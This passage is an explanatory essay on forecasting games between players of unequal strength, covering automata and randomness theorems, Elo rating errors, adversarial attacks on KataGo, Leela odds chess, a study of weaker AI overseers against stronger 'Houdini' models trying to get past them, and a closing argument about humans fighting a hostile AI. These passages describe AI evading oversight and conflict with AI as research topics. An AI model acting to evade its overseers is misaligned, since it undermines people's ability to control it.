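All these averages are for endless matches. Random searching against a 50-state opponent might need around 10¹⁷ rounds, or about 3,600 years at a million rounds a second, so a forecast for a shorter match has to account for the match's length.

A stronger player with unlimited memory can learn much faster. It can list all the automata the weaker player might be using and, in each round, guess whatever most of the remaining ones would show. Every wrong guess eliminates at least half of those remaining. Since log₂ of 10¹⁸⁵ is about 614, it makes at most about 614 wrong guesses against a 50-state opponent. Over a million rounds, its average would be above 0.998.

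For general *k*, the number of wrong guesses is at most *k* log₂(2k²), which grows in proportion to *k* log *k*. According to Neyman and Spencer, *Two-person repeated games with finite automata* (Neyman and Okada, 2000) shows that an unrestricted player can predict effectively against such an opponent in matches much longer than *k* log *k* rounds. Neyman conjectured that the unrestricted player can gain almost nothing in matches much shorter than that.

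In a match of *k* rounds or fewer, a weaker player with *k* states can toss its coin *k* times beforehand and never have to repeat the sequence, so even an unlimited opponent averages 0. The forecast for an unlimited player against a 50-state one is therefore 0 over 50 rounds, but nearly 1 per round over a million.

A weaker player whose memory grows during the match may still lose. According to *Growing Strategy Sets in Repeated Games*, if the number of strategies the weaker player can use grows more slowly than exponentially with the number of rounds, an unrestricted opponent can eventually limit it to the payoff it would get if it always had to choose first.

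### Players short of random bits

A player may have plenty of memory and still lack randomness. Playing matching pennies optimally for *n* rounds takes *n* random bits (one bit is the result of one fair coin toss). *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness* (Budinich and Fortnow, 2011) proves that if a player has fewer than (1 − γ)*n* bits, for some γ between 0 and 1, an opponent with unlimited computation can win an average of at least γ per round. With 60 bits for 100 rounds, for example, the player can expect to lose at least 40 in total.

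The opponent again follows the majority and eliminates possibilities, this time from a list of every way the tosses could have come out. Let *p* be the share of the remaining possibilities that agree with the majority in a given round. In that round, the opponent expects to win 2*p* − 1 and to learn H(*p*) bits about the tosses. These add up to at least 1 whenever *p* is between 1/2 and 1, so over *n* rounds they total at least *n*. Since there are only (1 − γ)*n* bits to learn, the opponent's expected winnings are at least γ*n*.

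*When Can Limited Randomness Be Used in Repeated Games?* (Hubáček, Naor and Ullman, 2015) extended this to all two-player zero-sum games in which optimal play requires randomness. In the small game from earlier, Column's optimal mix of 2/7 and 5/7 uses about 0.86 bits a round. If Column has only a fixed fraction of the bits it needs, Row can beat the value by a fixed amount per round, however long the match. *Randomness Requirements and Asymmetries in Nash Equilibria* (2023) notes, however, that some other repeated games need only a constant number of bits for an equilibrium.

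Working through every possible set of tosses takes exponential time, so these losses may not occur against an opponent with a realistic amount of computation. The weaker player can use a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a few random bits, called the seed, into a long sequence that looks random. The sequence isn't truly random, because there are only as many possible sequences as seeds. Using it is safe as long as the opponent can't distinguish it from random tosses in a reasonable time.

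Whether such generators exist depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a common candidate, since recovering the primes from the product seems difficult. Most of modern cryptography depends on one-way functions, but nobody has proved that they exist. Budinich and Fortnow showed that if they do, players limited to polynomial time can get very close to an equilibrium with nᵟ bits, for any δ above 0 and large enough *n*. When δ is 1/2, that would be about a thousand bits for a million rounds. If one-way functions don't exist, this is impossible.

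Hubáček and colleagues proved the negative part for zero-sum games in general. Without one-way functions, an efficient opponent can work out enough about the seed to beat the value of the game whenever the number of random bits grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Their proof guarantees an advantage in only a single round, so the average advantage it guarantees shrinks as the match gets longer. They left open whether an efficient opponent can always gain a fixed amount per round.

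A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the stronger player has enough computation to break the weaker player's generator. If the stronger player can try every seed, the weaker player is no better off than if it had used the seed alone. If the stronger player can't, even a large advantage in computing power may gain it almost nothing.

### What carries over to chess and Go

In small repeated games, a weak player can protect itself with very little memory or computation by randomising. Someone playing rock-paper-scissors against a supercomputer can let a die choose each sign, and will break even on average as long as the supercomputer can't see the die. If the person chooses the signs in their head instead, the supercomputer is likely to win overall, because people are bad at producing random-looking sequences.

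The die works because everyone knows the optimal mix. In chess and Go, the weaker player cannot compute an optimal strategy, and rolling a die does not replace one. A novice who picks at random among five moves that look good will still lose if all five are bad, and cannot tell which moves are bad.

The theorems about automata leave this difficulty out. Ben-Porath distinguishes the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of selecting one, and deals only with the complexity of the strategy itself. His players can have any strategy that fits in their automaton, however hard it was to find. In chess, stronger players are stronger mainly because they are better at finding good moves, so a champion doesn't need exponentially more memory than a novice to win nearly every game.

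In heads-up limit hold'em, the difficulty can disappear once somebody has calculated a strategy. A computer far weaker than the ones that calculated Cepheus's strategy could follow it, given enough storage and a source of random numbers, and even an opponent with unlimited computation would gain almost nothing against it. Nobody can give a chess novice a comparable strategy for the full game.

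## Estimating the result from records of play

Two club players' past results show how well they play chess, which can't be worked out from the rules of the game. A forecaster can use those results even if the two have never met, because a rating system compares players through the opponents they have in common.

In the Elo system each player has a single number. If the stronger player's rating is *D* points higher, the formula is:

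expected score of the stronger player = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. For a gap of 200 points, 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, so the stronger player's expected score is 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

| Gap in points | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 10 to 1 |
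| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 100 to 1 |

The ratio grows tenfold with every 400 points. Suppose A is 200 points above B, and B is 200 points above C. A's ratio against B is 3.16 to 1, and so is B's against C. The formula multiplies the two and gives A a ratio of 10 to 1 against C, even if A and C have never played.

After each game, a player's rating changes by this rule:

new rating = old rating + K × (actual score − expected score)

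*K* sets how much one game changes a rating. If *K* is 20, a player who draws with someone 200 points lower loses 20 × (0.76 − 0.5), or about 5 points, and would have gained about 5 by winning. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a few recent events can change the rating too much if *K* is too large, and the rating lags behind real changes in strength if *K* is too small. FIDE, the international chess federation, uses 40 for newcomers and 10 for experienced players above 2400. A player who keeps doing better than the formula predicts keeps gaining points until the predictions match the player's results.

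### Why an expected score is not a chance of winning

An expected score of 0.76 could mean 76 wins and 24 losses in 100 games, or 52 wins and 48 draws. To work out the chance of a win, the forecaster also needs to know how often such players draw.

Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, fitted a model of wins, draws and losses to 7,674,837 tournament games from January 2016 to April 2023. When the two players' average rating was about 1800, they drew 22% of their games. At about 2400 they drew 40%. The computer program at the end of his paper gives these forecasts for two games in which White is 200 points stronger:

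| White's and Black's ratings | White wins | Draw | Black wins | White's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 and 1700 | 68% | 20% | 12% | 0.78 |
| 2500 and 2300 | 60% | 33% | 7% | 0.76 |

The expected scores are almost the same, but the weaker master loses less often than the weaker club player and also wins less often.

The Elo formula also doesn't account for who moves first. Milvang found that playing White was worth about 19 rating points at the lower level and 36 at the higher one. *Predicting the Outcome of Chess Games*, a 2026 post on the chess site Lichess, gives a similar figure, 35 points. It uses over-the-board games from the last ten years between players rated 2500 or more, but doesn't give the number of games.

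The post works through a game between a 2600-rated player with White and a 2550-rated player with Black. Adding 35 points for playing White makes the rating gap 85, so White is clearly the favourite, with an expected score of 0.62. Players rated 2600 draw about 60% of their games with each other, and the gap reduces this to 52.8%, which still makes a draw the most likely result. Draws give White 0.264 points on average, and the other 0.356 must come from wins. White therefore has a 35.6% chance of winning and Black has an 11.6% chance.

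### How well the formula fits real games

In *The Elo rating system* (2011), Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE for years, checked the formula against 1.54 million games, nearly all those that FIDE rated between October 2007 and August 2010. The results followed the formula's S-shaped curve, but the favourites scored less than it predicted. In 3,180 games where the favourite led by 240 rating points, the predicted score was 80%, but the favourites scored about 76%, which is what the formula predicts for a lead of 200. Across the data, the favourites scored roughly what the formula predicts for five-sixths of their actual lead.

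The error then grew. In *Compression and Calculation Improvements*, Sonas (2024) examined millions of games from the previous five years and found that players with a 200-point lead scored 68% instead of the predicted 76%. The formula predicts 68% for a lead of only 131 points. ChessBase's *What's Wrong With the Elo System?* reports a similar result for 22,150 games from 2017 to 2019 between players rated in the 1900s and players rated in the 1400s. The stronger players scored 86.6%, while the formula predicts about 95% for a gap of 500 points.

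Sonas blames the ratings that newcomers start with. Large numbers of young players joined the list with ratings below their real strength. They took points from established opponents, who then became underrated and took points from others. This lowered ratings more at the bottom of the list than at the top, so rating gaps widened even though the differences in strength had not grown.

One reader of the 2011 article suggested that FIDE's 400-point rule was another cause. The rule treated any rating lead above 400 points as exactly 400, so a favourite's expected score could never exceed 92%. Someone who nearly always beat much weaker opponents could therefore keep gaining points from them and become overrated. That may have happened to titled players, who scored over 95% in about 17,000 such games in 2010 and 2011. The rule can't explain the error among lower-rated players, because favourites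 rated below 2400 averaged 92% or less in games with gaps this large.

In March 2024 FIDE moved every rating between 1000 and 2000 two-fifths of the way towards 2000. A player on 1200 went up to 1520 and a player on 1700 to 1820, so the gap between them fell from 500 points to 300 without either playing a game. Sonas's simulations suggested that this would remove about two-thirds of the error. A forecaster therefore needs to know the date of a rating, because with ratings from before the change the result is likely to be closer than the formula gives. Milvang's games are also all from before the change, but he adjusted the ratings to allow for it.

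The time limit also affects the score. Sonas found that players rated 500 points above their opponents scored about 85% at standard speed, 83% in rapid games and 82% in blitz. The choice of players can change the shape of the curve. When he kept only the games in which both players were rated at least 2200, the results fell along a straight line. In 2002 he had recommended replacing the curve with a straight line because he had studied only strong players. He withdrew that advice after seeing results from the whole pool.

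### Gaps that nobody has measured

Evidence becomes scarce as the rating gap grows. The 2011 data include 836 games with a gap of exactly 400 points but only 53 with a gap of exactly 700. Favourites with leads of 700 to 900 points typically scored between 98% and 100%, which agrees with the formula. Few games are available to test the formula above 900 points, because champions hardly ever play rated games against beginners.

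The formula still gives an expected score for such a game by adding up the gaps between players who do meet, so any errors in those gaps add up too. For two players 2,000 points apart, it gives the weaker one an expected score of 1 in 100,000. If each point were worth only as much as the 68% result implies, the true gap would be 1,310 points and the expected score about 1 in 1,900, more than fifty times higher. It would take many thousands of games to find out which figure is closer. titotal's estimate of a 1 in 1.3 million chance against Stockfish corresponds to a gap of about 2,450 points, far larger than any in Sonas's data.

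Formulas for draws have the same weakness. In the Lichess post, the number of draws falls in a straight line as the gap grows, dropping below zero above 424 points. The post suggests setting a minimum.

FIDE's 92% limit was another way of dealing with large rating gaps, and players could take advantage of it. At a *K* of 10, every win against a far weaker opponent was worth 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points, however certain the win was. ChessBase's *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule* repeats a report that FIDE changed the rule weeks after Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, gained nine points from 11 wins against players rated as low as 1800 (11 × 0.8 = 8.8).

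### When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A

Ratings put all the players in one order, so they cannot describe a cycle. If three people play rock-paper-scissors, and one always plays rock, one paper and one scissors, each always beats one opponent and loses to the other. All three end up with the same rating, and the formula predicts 0.5 for every pairing, although every result is certain.

A milder cycle can make the formula pick the wrong favourite. Suppose three players play 100 games against each other, with no draws:

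- A beats B 70–30.
- B beats C 70–30.
- C beats A 60–40.

A has won 110 games in total, B 100 and C 90. The ratings that match these totals put A about 23 points above B and B about 23 above C. The formula then predicts that A will score 57% against C, but A has scored 40%. More games wouldn't help if the pattern stayed the same. The forecaster would do better to use the games between A and C instead of the ratings.

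*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) compared strategies in nine two-player zero-sum games to study how common cycles are in games that people play. It pictures a game as a spinning top, with height representing strength and width representing the number of cycles among strategies of similar strength. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles beat one another in cycles. It is narrow at both ends because beginners mostly lose in the same ways and few styles survive near perfect play.

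They measured the width by finding a Nash equilibrium among all the strategies, setting aside the ones it used as a group, and repeating this with the rest. In rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium uses all three signs, so the first group has three members. If the strategies formed a strict order, every group would contain only one strategy.

*JiangJun* (2023) applies this method to more than 10,000 games of Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, between people on a gaming site. The cycles were strongest among players with mid-range ratings, as the spinning top hypothesis predicts.

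This should reassure anyone forecasting a champion's game against a novice, since the champion is near the narrow end and far above the novice. But such a study can only find cycles among strategies that somebody has played. In Go, researchers trained a new kind of opponent and found a cycle that included both amateurs and the strongest program available.

### The attacks on KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by surrounding it. KataGo is a free Go program, first released in 2019, that learned mainly by playing against itself. It uses a neural network to judge positions and suggest moves, and it searches ahead. Researchers measure the search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. With a few thousand visits, KataGo is much stronger than any human.

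In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program only to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Wang and colleagues could give positions to that network but couldn't look inside it. They trained their program first against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as it improved.

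The first attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search, though its training used only 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer Go scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then prevented KataGo from passing until a pass could not affect the result, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

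They repeated the training against the repaired program, and the new attacker found a more serious weakness. The attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it lost the ring, often until only one move before. With 4,096 visits, KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. With ten million visits, which took over an hour a move on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

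A score of 97.3% would normally put the attacker about 620 Elo points above KataGo. Yet amateurs easily beat the attacker, because it plays badly against anyone who doesn't fall for the ring. Their ratings would therefore have to be more than 620 points above KataGo's, even though KataGo beats every professional.

People could also learn the method. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a professional would be virtually certain to beat anyone.

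KataGo's record contained no sign of its weakness to the ring attack. Professionals and enthusiasts had used the program for years, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Millions more games of the same kind would have made KataGo's rating more precise without revealing the weakness. The attack showed that KataGo had high exploitability, which ratings don't measure.

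### Attempts to defend it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network used only 32 visits. After more training against the improved versions, the attacker won 47% of games against the same network using 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later networks from this programme. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of that work, adds a result at a higher search level. Each new network in the table had trained on earlier attacks, and each new attacker had trained against later networks.

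| KataGo network | Visits per move | Games won by the newest ring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, before any defence | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

Another attacker won 91% of its games against the December 2023 network, which used 512 visits, by getting it to give away two stones for no reason. This attack did not involve rings, and it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

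Tseng and colleagues tried two more defences. The first was nine rounds of training in which KataGo trained against an attacker and a new attacker then trained against KataGo. The final version of KataGo beat all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker still won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits. A separate attacker, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. For the second defence, they built a Go program with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. A ring attacker won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits.

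The defences made attacks take more compute. Training against a known attack took little compute and worked well against that attack, but every defended program still lost often to a new attack. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes this weakness, because a program that plays only copies of itself gets little practice against strategies it would never choose.

Their May 2024 results appear to be the latest published win rates for these attacks, so it is uncertain how KataGo's 2026 networks would do against them. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo 2–1, taking a two-stone handicap in each game. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Shin Jin-seo targets two wins in landmark Go showdown against KataGo* quotes him as saying before the match that a player could once lure a Go program into mistakes but now had to "meet it with skill". The Korea Times' *Humans strike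 back* (2026) reports that he concentrated on territory and avoided aggressive fighting in the deciding game. The match is therefore weak evidence on whether the ring attack still works.

A three-game result is weak evidence about the size of the gap between two players, since a player with only a 30% chance in each game would win at least two out of three about 22% of the time. Shin would not claim that he could beat KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap, and Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, quotes him as saying that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game".

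### Ratings for a weaker overseer and a stronger system

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, used Elo ratings to study whether a weaker AI system can oversee a stronger one. They treated oversight as a game between a Guard, the overseer, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. Every language model played both roles, and they fitted a separate rating for each model in each role to the win rates between all the pairs.

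They then asked how these ratings depend on general ability. For that they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbots' answers. If *g* is a model's general rating, their curve for its rating in a particular game, E(g), has three parts:

- **Below g₁**, the model can't really play the game, and E(g) stays at a low level E₁.
- **Between g₁ and g₂**, it rises in a straight line, E(g) = E₁ + α(g − g₁).
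- **Above g₂**, the model has nothing more to gain from greater ability, and E(g) stays at a high level E₂.

The slope α measures how much of a general lead carries over into the game. If α is 0.5, a model with a general lead of 200 points has a lead of 100 points in the game, and its expected score is 0.64 instead of 0.76. If both models are above g₂, the general lead has no effect and the expected score is 0.5.

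Engels and colleagues checked this shape on a version of Nim in which two players take turns counting to 21, adding 1 to 4 each time. Whoever says "21" wins. The first player can always win by saying 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21, because whatever the opponent adds, the first player can add enough to make the two turns total 5. Language models read the rules and wrote programs that played one another. The ratings were flat at first, rose with general ability, and levelled off once the models found the winning method. The fit was worse among the weaker models. Engels and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena scores partly reflect what people like in an answer, not only ability.

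In Debate, the Guard is a judge that reads an argument between two AI debaters and decides which side is correct. On the TruthfulQA question set, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. On another set, BoolQ, capability made little difference in either role.

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 51.7% for Debate at a general gap of 400 points. This is the chance that a whole chain of oversight succeeds, not a weak judge's chance in a single debate. In the chain, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so Engels and colleagues multiplied the chances for the separate steps and chose the number of steps that gave the highest overall chance. With two steps, for example, a 72% chance at each would give about 52% overall.

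If the 400-point gap carried over fully into a single contest, the weaker side's expected score would be only 9%. The Debate figure is much higher partly because a debater's general ability barely affects the results of Debate. However, that figure is calculated from fitted lines, and Engels and colleagues did not run such a chain. The debaters in their data also had not trained against the judges they faced, and KataGo's results changed completely once an opponent had trained against it.

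## Adjusting for an unequal start in handicap chess

The Elo formula assumes that the players start level. If the stronger player starts without a queen, the ratings favor one player and the position favors the other. The stronger player's position is almost certainly lost against perfect play, though nobody has proved it. But the rating gap may be so large that the stronger player still wins most games. The forecaster needs to know how much of the gap the missing queen cancels, which varies with the players and the time limit.

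### An amateur against Stockfish

titotal, whose rating is about 1100 on FIDE's scale, tested how large a handicap he would need to beat Stockfish. He played version 14 at the strongest setting on Lichess, where it calculates for about a second a move. On level terms, the formula gives him the 1 in 1.3 million chance mentioned earlier.

| Stockfish starts without | Games | titotal's wins |
|---|---|---|
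| Its queen | 10 | About 90% |
| Both bishops | 4 | 50% |
| One rook | About 50 | About 2% |

He also tried a few games at knight odds and lost them all.

At queen odds he avoided obvious blunders and exchanged pieces whenever he could. Players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, so he began with 39 points against 30. Exchanging all the bishops and knights would leave 27 against 18. His lead would grow from 30% to 50%, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

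By the same count, a rook is worth only one point less than two bishops, but titotal found rook odds far harder. A rook starts in the corner and usually comes into play late. He was in effect playing the opening with equal forces, and by the time his extra rook could help, Stockfish had usually won back much of the difference.

If the stronger player only broke even without two bishops, that handicap would be worth the whole gap of about 2,450 rating points, far more than games between people suggest. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run a family of odds-playing programs. Kaufman thinks a knight is worth about 1,000 points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. He puts it at about 600 when he plays someone rated 1800 (he is rated 2400), and at perhaps 50 between eight-year-olds. Weak players lose pieces so often that one missing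 knight hardly matters.

Four games are too few to measure the value of two bishops, and the formula is unreliable for such a large gap. Stockfish's way of choosing moves probably also helped titotal.

### Playing for the opponent's mistakes

Stockfish looks for the move that would do best against replies as good as its own. In a lost position this is a poor guide, because every move loses against perfect play. An engine may then run its king across the board to delay checkmate by a few moves, even though a novice might never have found it.

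A player can instead choose the move that this opponent is most likely to answer badly. Row did something similar in the earlier small game by playing Top every time, at the risk of falling below the game's value. At queen odds, the stronger player can guarantee nothing better than a loss, so they give up no guarantee by playing for mistakes.

Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples from Leela, an engine that plays this way at odds. Leela retreats a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsens its position, and aims for pawn structures that people have rarely seen. An engine of similar strength would probably punish the retreat, but people often don't.

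### How the Leela odds bots learned

Leela Chess Zero is a free engine that volunteers built on the design of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Its first odds-playing versions combined an ordinary network with "contempt", a setting that adjusts the engine's evaluations for a weaker opponent. This worked badly with several pieces missing, according to Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024). The network often seemed to evaluate positions as if the missing bishops were still there.

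The developers then trained networks for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes training on games in which Leela started without a knight against an engine that imitated strong human play. Kaufman says in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that each new network needs between 100,000 and 500,000 such games. Another developer, Kolby Mcgowan, explains in the same discussion that the two sides never swap colours in training. The network therefore learns to predict odds play from one colour and human play from the other, so the engine can search for moves that people are likely to answer wrongly.

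### Slow games in Jerusalem

Most of the bots' games are fast. The largest set of slow games comes from 29 November 2025, when 19 strong players met at a chess club in Jerusalem. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to 12 games at once on a home computer. The organisers offered prize money and ruled out cheating. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* reports that Leela won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds, drew 8 and lost 5.

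Leela scored 22 out of 31, or 71%. The Elo formula turns this into a rating lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.71/0.29) ≈ 155 points

The opponents' average rating was 2166, so Leela played like someone rated 2321. Leela Chess Zero gives the same figure. A forecaster could use 2321 as Leela's rating for slow games at rook odds, which gives it an expected score of about 0.67 against a player rated 2200.

With only 31 games, however, the uncertainty from chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere between about 2220 and 2460. The figure also varied with the opposition. In 17 games against titled players, Leela's performance rating was 2417. In the other 14 it scored 75%, but against much weaker players, so the formula gives only about 2200.

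Leela Chess Zero's explanation is that the engine readily allows an early draw by repetition when it is well behind, and weaker players accept while stronger ones play on. The Jerusalem games don't fit this well, because the titled players drew more often (5 of 17 games) than the others (3 of 14). Underrated opponents may be a better explanation. Twelve of the 17 people who played at rook odds were aged 12 to 23, and young players' ratings often lag behind their real strength. If these players were underrated, 2321 is too low.

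The event's format also favoured Leela. Players who won at rook odds in the first round moved to knight odds in the second, so the rook-odds total includes only one game from each of them. Leela won both knight-odds games, one of them against the highest-rated player at the event.

The people who won at rook odds had to play very accurately. Lichess scores each player's accuracy using Stockfish's evaluations of their moves. Nobody won with a score below 97%, and some players lost with 90 to 92%. Leela usually reduced its disadvantage gradually until one serious mistake by its opponent made the game close.

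### Grandmasters on the clock

Leela has done better against much stronger players when they had less time. These are some of its results:

| Pieces missing and opponent | Time for each player | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight, Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Knight, Joel Benjamin | Slow ("classical") | 1, 5, 2 | 44% |
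| Knight, Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 13, 2, 1 | 88% |
| Rook, Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 7, 5, 2 | 68% |
| Rook, players in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |

The match with Lenderman was unofficial. For comparison, Marcogio9 reports that an earlier engine, Komodo Dragon, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three knight-odds matches against grandmasters.

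Nakamura scored 12.5% against Leela Chess Zero at knight odds, which was unusually good. Other top-50 players had scored 4% in 80 games against the same version, without a win (Kaufman, 2025, *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that Nakamura then expected a missing rook to help him more than it did. He had White in eight of the 14 rook-odds games, and Leela's developers think White is worth about 100 rating points in odds chess, much more than in ordinary chess.

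Benjamin's win is the main counterexample. Blass (2025) discusses it with Kaufman in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* and notes that Leela had also lost twice to a player well below grandmaster level, in games with 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move. Benjamin won the first two games. After the third game, the developers raised Leela's limit from 20,000 to 30,000 positions a move, and Leela then won one game and drew the rest. Kaufman acknowledges that the better results after the change may have been a coincidence.

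In the blitz games at rook odds, Leela's performance rating against the top 50 was 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Leela hardly uses the clock, so a longer time limit mainly helps the human player. After Jerusalem, the Leela Chess Zero project estimated that an evenly matched opponent in slow games would be rated about 2400 at rook odds and 2600 at knight odds.

In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore a version of Leela over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. This version gives up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 or so games against the stronger entrants, who had three minutes per game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move.

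International masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games at the new limit. Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 in blitz, lost on the first day but won 20–14 overall. The next best score was 25–32, and nobody else came close to an even score. The extra second per move helped because the humans' wins took more than 70 moves on average.

### Problems with the records

Christopher Whittington, a chess programmer, objected that blitz games prove little because anyone can make silly mistakes at that speed. He told Kaufman that the bots should play games of 30 minutes or an hour (Whittington, 2026, *Queen for Knight challenge*). Kaufman replied that titled players won't play long games for small prizes, and that cheating with an engine is easier when players have more time. He expects the bots' ratings to fall by several hundred points in slow games. Whittington's objection is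 fair if somebody uses the blitz results to forecast a slow game.

The much larger set of casual games on Lichess has other problems. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts them by handicap, time limit and the person's rating, and suggests that they may overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning often stop or choose a smaller handicap, while people who keep losing carry on. Many copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than usual. A reader added that people may resign early because the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. In one rating group, a single person who played over a thousand games distorted the result.

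Even these casual games show how much the choice of engine matters. At queen odds, titotal, rated 1100, beat Stockfish about nine times in ten. In 2024, Leela Chess Zero's developers estimated its performance rating with the same handicap at between 2000 and 2700, depending on the time limit. His result was much better than those ratings would suggest, mainly because Stockfish was not trying to induce his mistakes.

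### Why searching further can make odds play worse

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, found that when Leela used its ordinary search in odds games, its results improved as it examined more positions before each move, up to a point, and then got worse. That point was about 800 positions at queen odds, 10,000 at rook odds and 20,000 at knight odds.

Ordinary search builds a tree of possible continuations, adding one position at a time. At each position already in the tree, it follows the move with the highest total of two numbers:

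Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions found so far after that move. P is the probability the network assigned to the move before the search, N is the number of visits to the position, *n* is the number of those visits that tried this move, and *c* is a constant. The second number makes the search try likely moves early. It shrinks as a move gets more visits, so the choice gradually depends more on Q.

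The search uses the same rule for the opponent's moves, with Q measured from the opponent's side. As it continues, more and more of its visits go to the opponent's best reply. A deeper search therefore models a better opponent, which is a mistake when the real opponent is a person who will often miss that reply.

Suppose Leela is losing and can set a trap. If the opponent makes the natural capture, Leela's chance of winning is 90%, but one difficult reply reduces it to 5%. A solid alternative gives Leela a 20% chance. After ten visits to the position following the trap, the search might have tried the capture eight times and the difficult reply twice, so the trap scores 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 5% = 73%. With thousands of visits, nearly all go to the difficult reply because it scores better for the opponent. The trap's score drops towards 5%, and Leela plays the solid move.

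Joshi's method, search-contempt, changes how the search treats the opponent's replies:

1. For Leela's own moves, use the ordinary rule throughout.
2. For the opponent's moves, use the ordinary rule until the position has had a set number of visits.
3. Record how those visits were divided among the replies, and freeze the shares.
4. For every later visit, draw a reply at random in the same proportions, however good or bad the replies turn out to be.

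In the example, a limit of ten keeps the natural capture's share at 80%. The search can then examine thousands of positions to improve Leela's play without improving the simulated opponent's. The trap still scores about 73%, so Leela sets it.

The trap is better than the solid move unless the real opponent finds the difficult reply more than about 82% of the time. Against someone who always finds it, the trap reduces Leela's chance from 20% to 5%.

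Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against one fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Those figures come from games against a single opponent. Joshi reports that the odds bots gained about 150 rating points overall against people online, enough to turn an even match into a 70% score.

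The method hasn't fully solved the problem. Freezing the replies too early can make Leela miss a strong one and blunder, so the developers now divide the visits between ordinary search and the frozen shares. Mcgowan says the search still eventually abandons its traps.

Some of Leela's unusual play would be sensible against any opponent. One player suggested that its habit of avoiding exchanges was a trick that works on people but probably not on engines. Kaufman disagreed, because being behind 9 to 8 is better than being behind 5 to 4 whoever the opponent is. The same arithmetic led titotal to exchange pieces when he was ahead. Kaufman also reports that programs trained on human games do about as well against the bots as people of the same strength. The bots' advantage over ordinary engines is probably smaller when the opponent is a conventional engine, though he thinks it remains.

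### What odds chess says about conflict with AI

titotal ran his experiment because of an argument about AI. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, had compared people fighting an AI more capable than themselves to an amateur playing a chess grandmaster. As titotal reports it, Miles thought there was no point in working through the details, because "you just cannot expect to win against a superior opponent".

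titotal answered that he can beat a superior opponent if he has an extra queen. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have far more resources than it did, including the world's armies and control of the electricity and computers it ran on. In his view some imbalance is always too large for intelligence to overcome. He adds that people might also win by working with a less intelligent AI that they could control.

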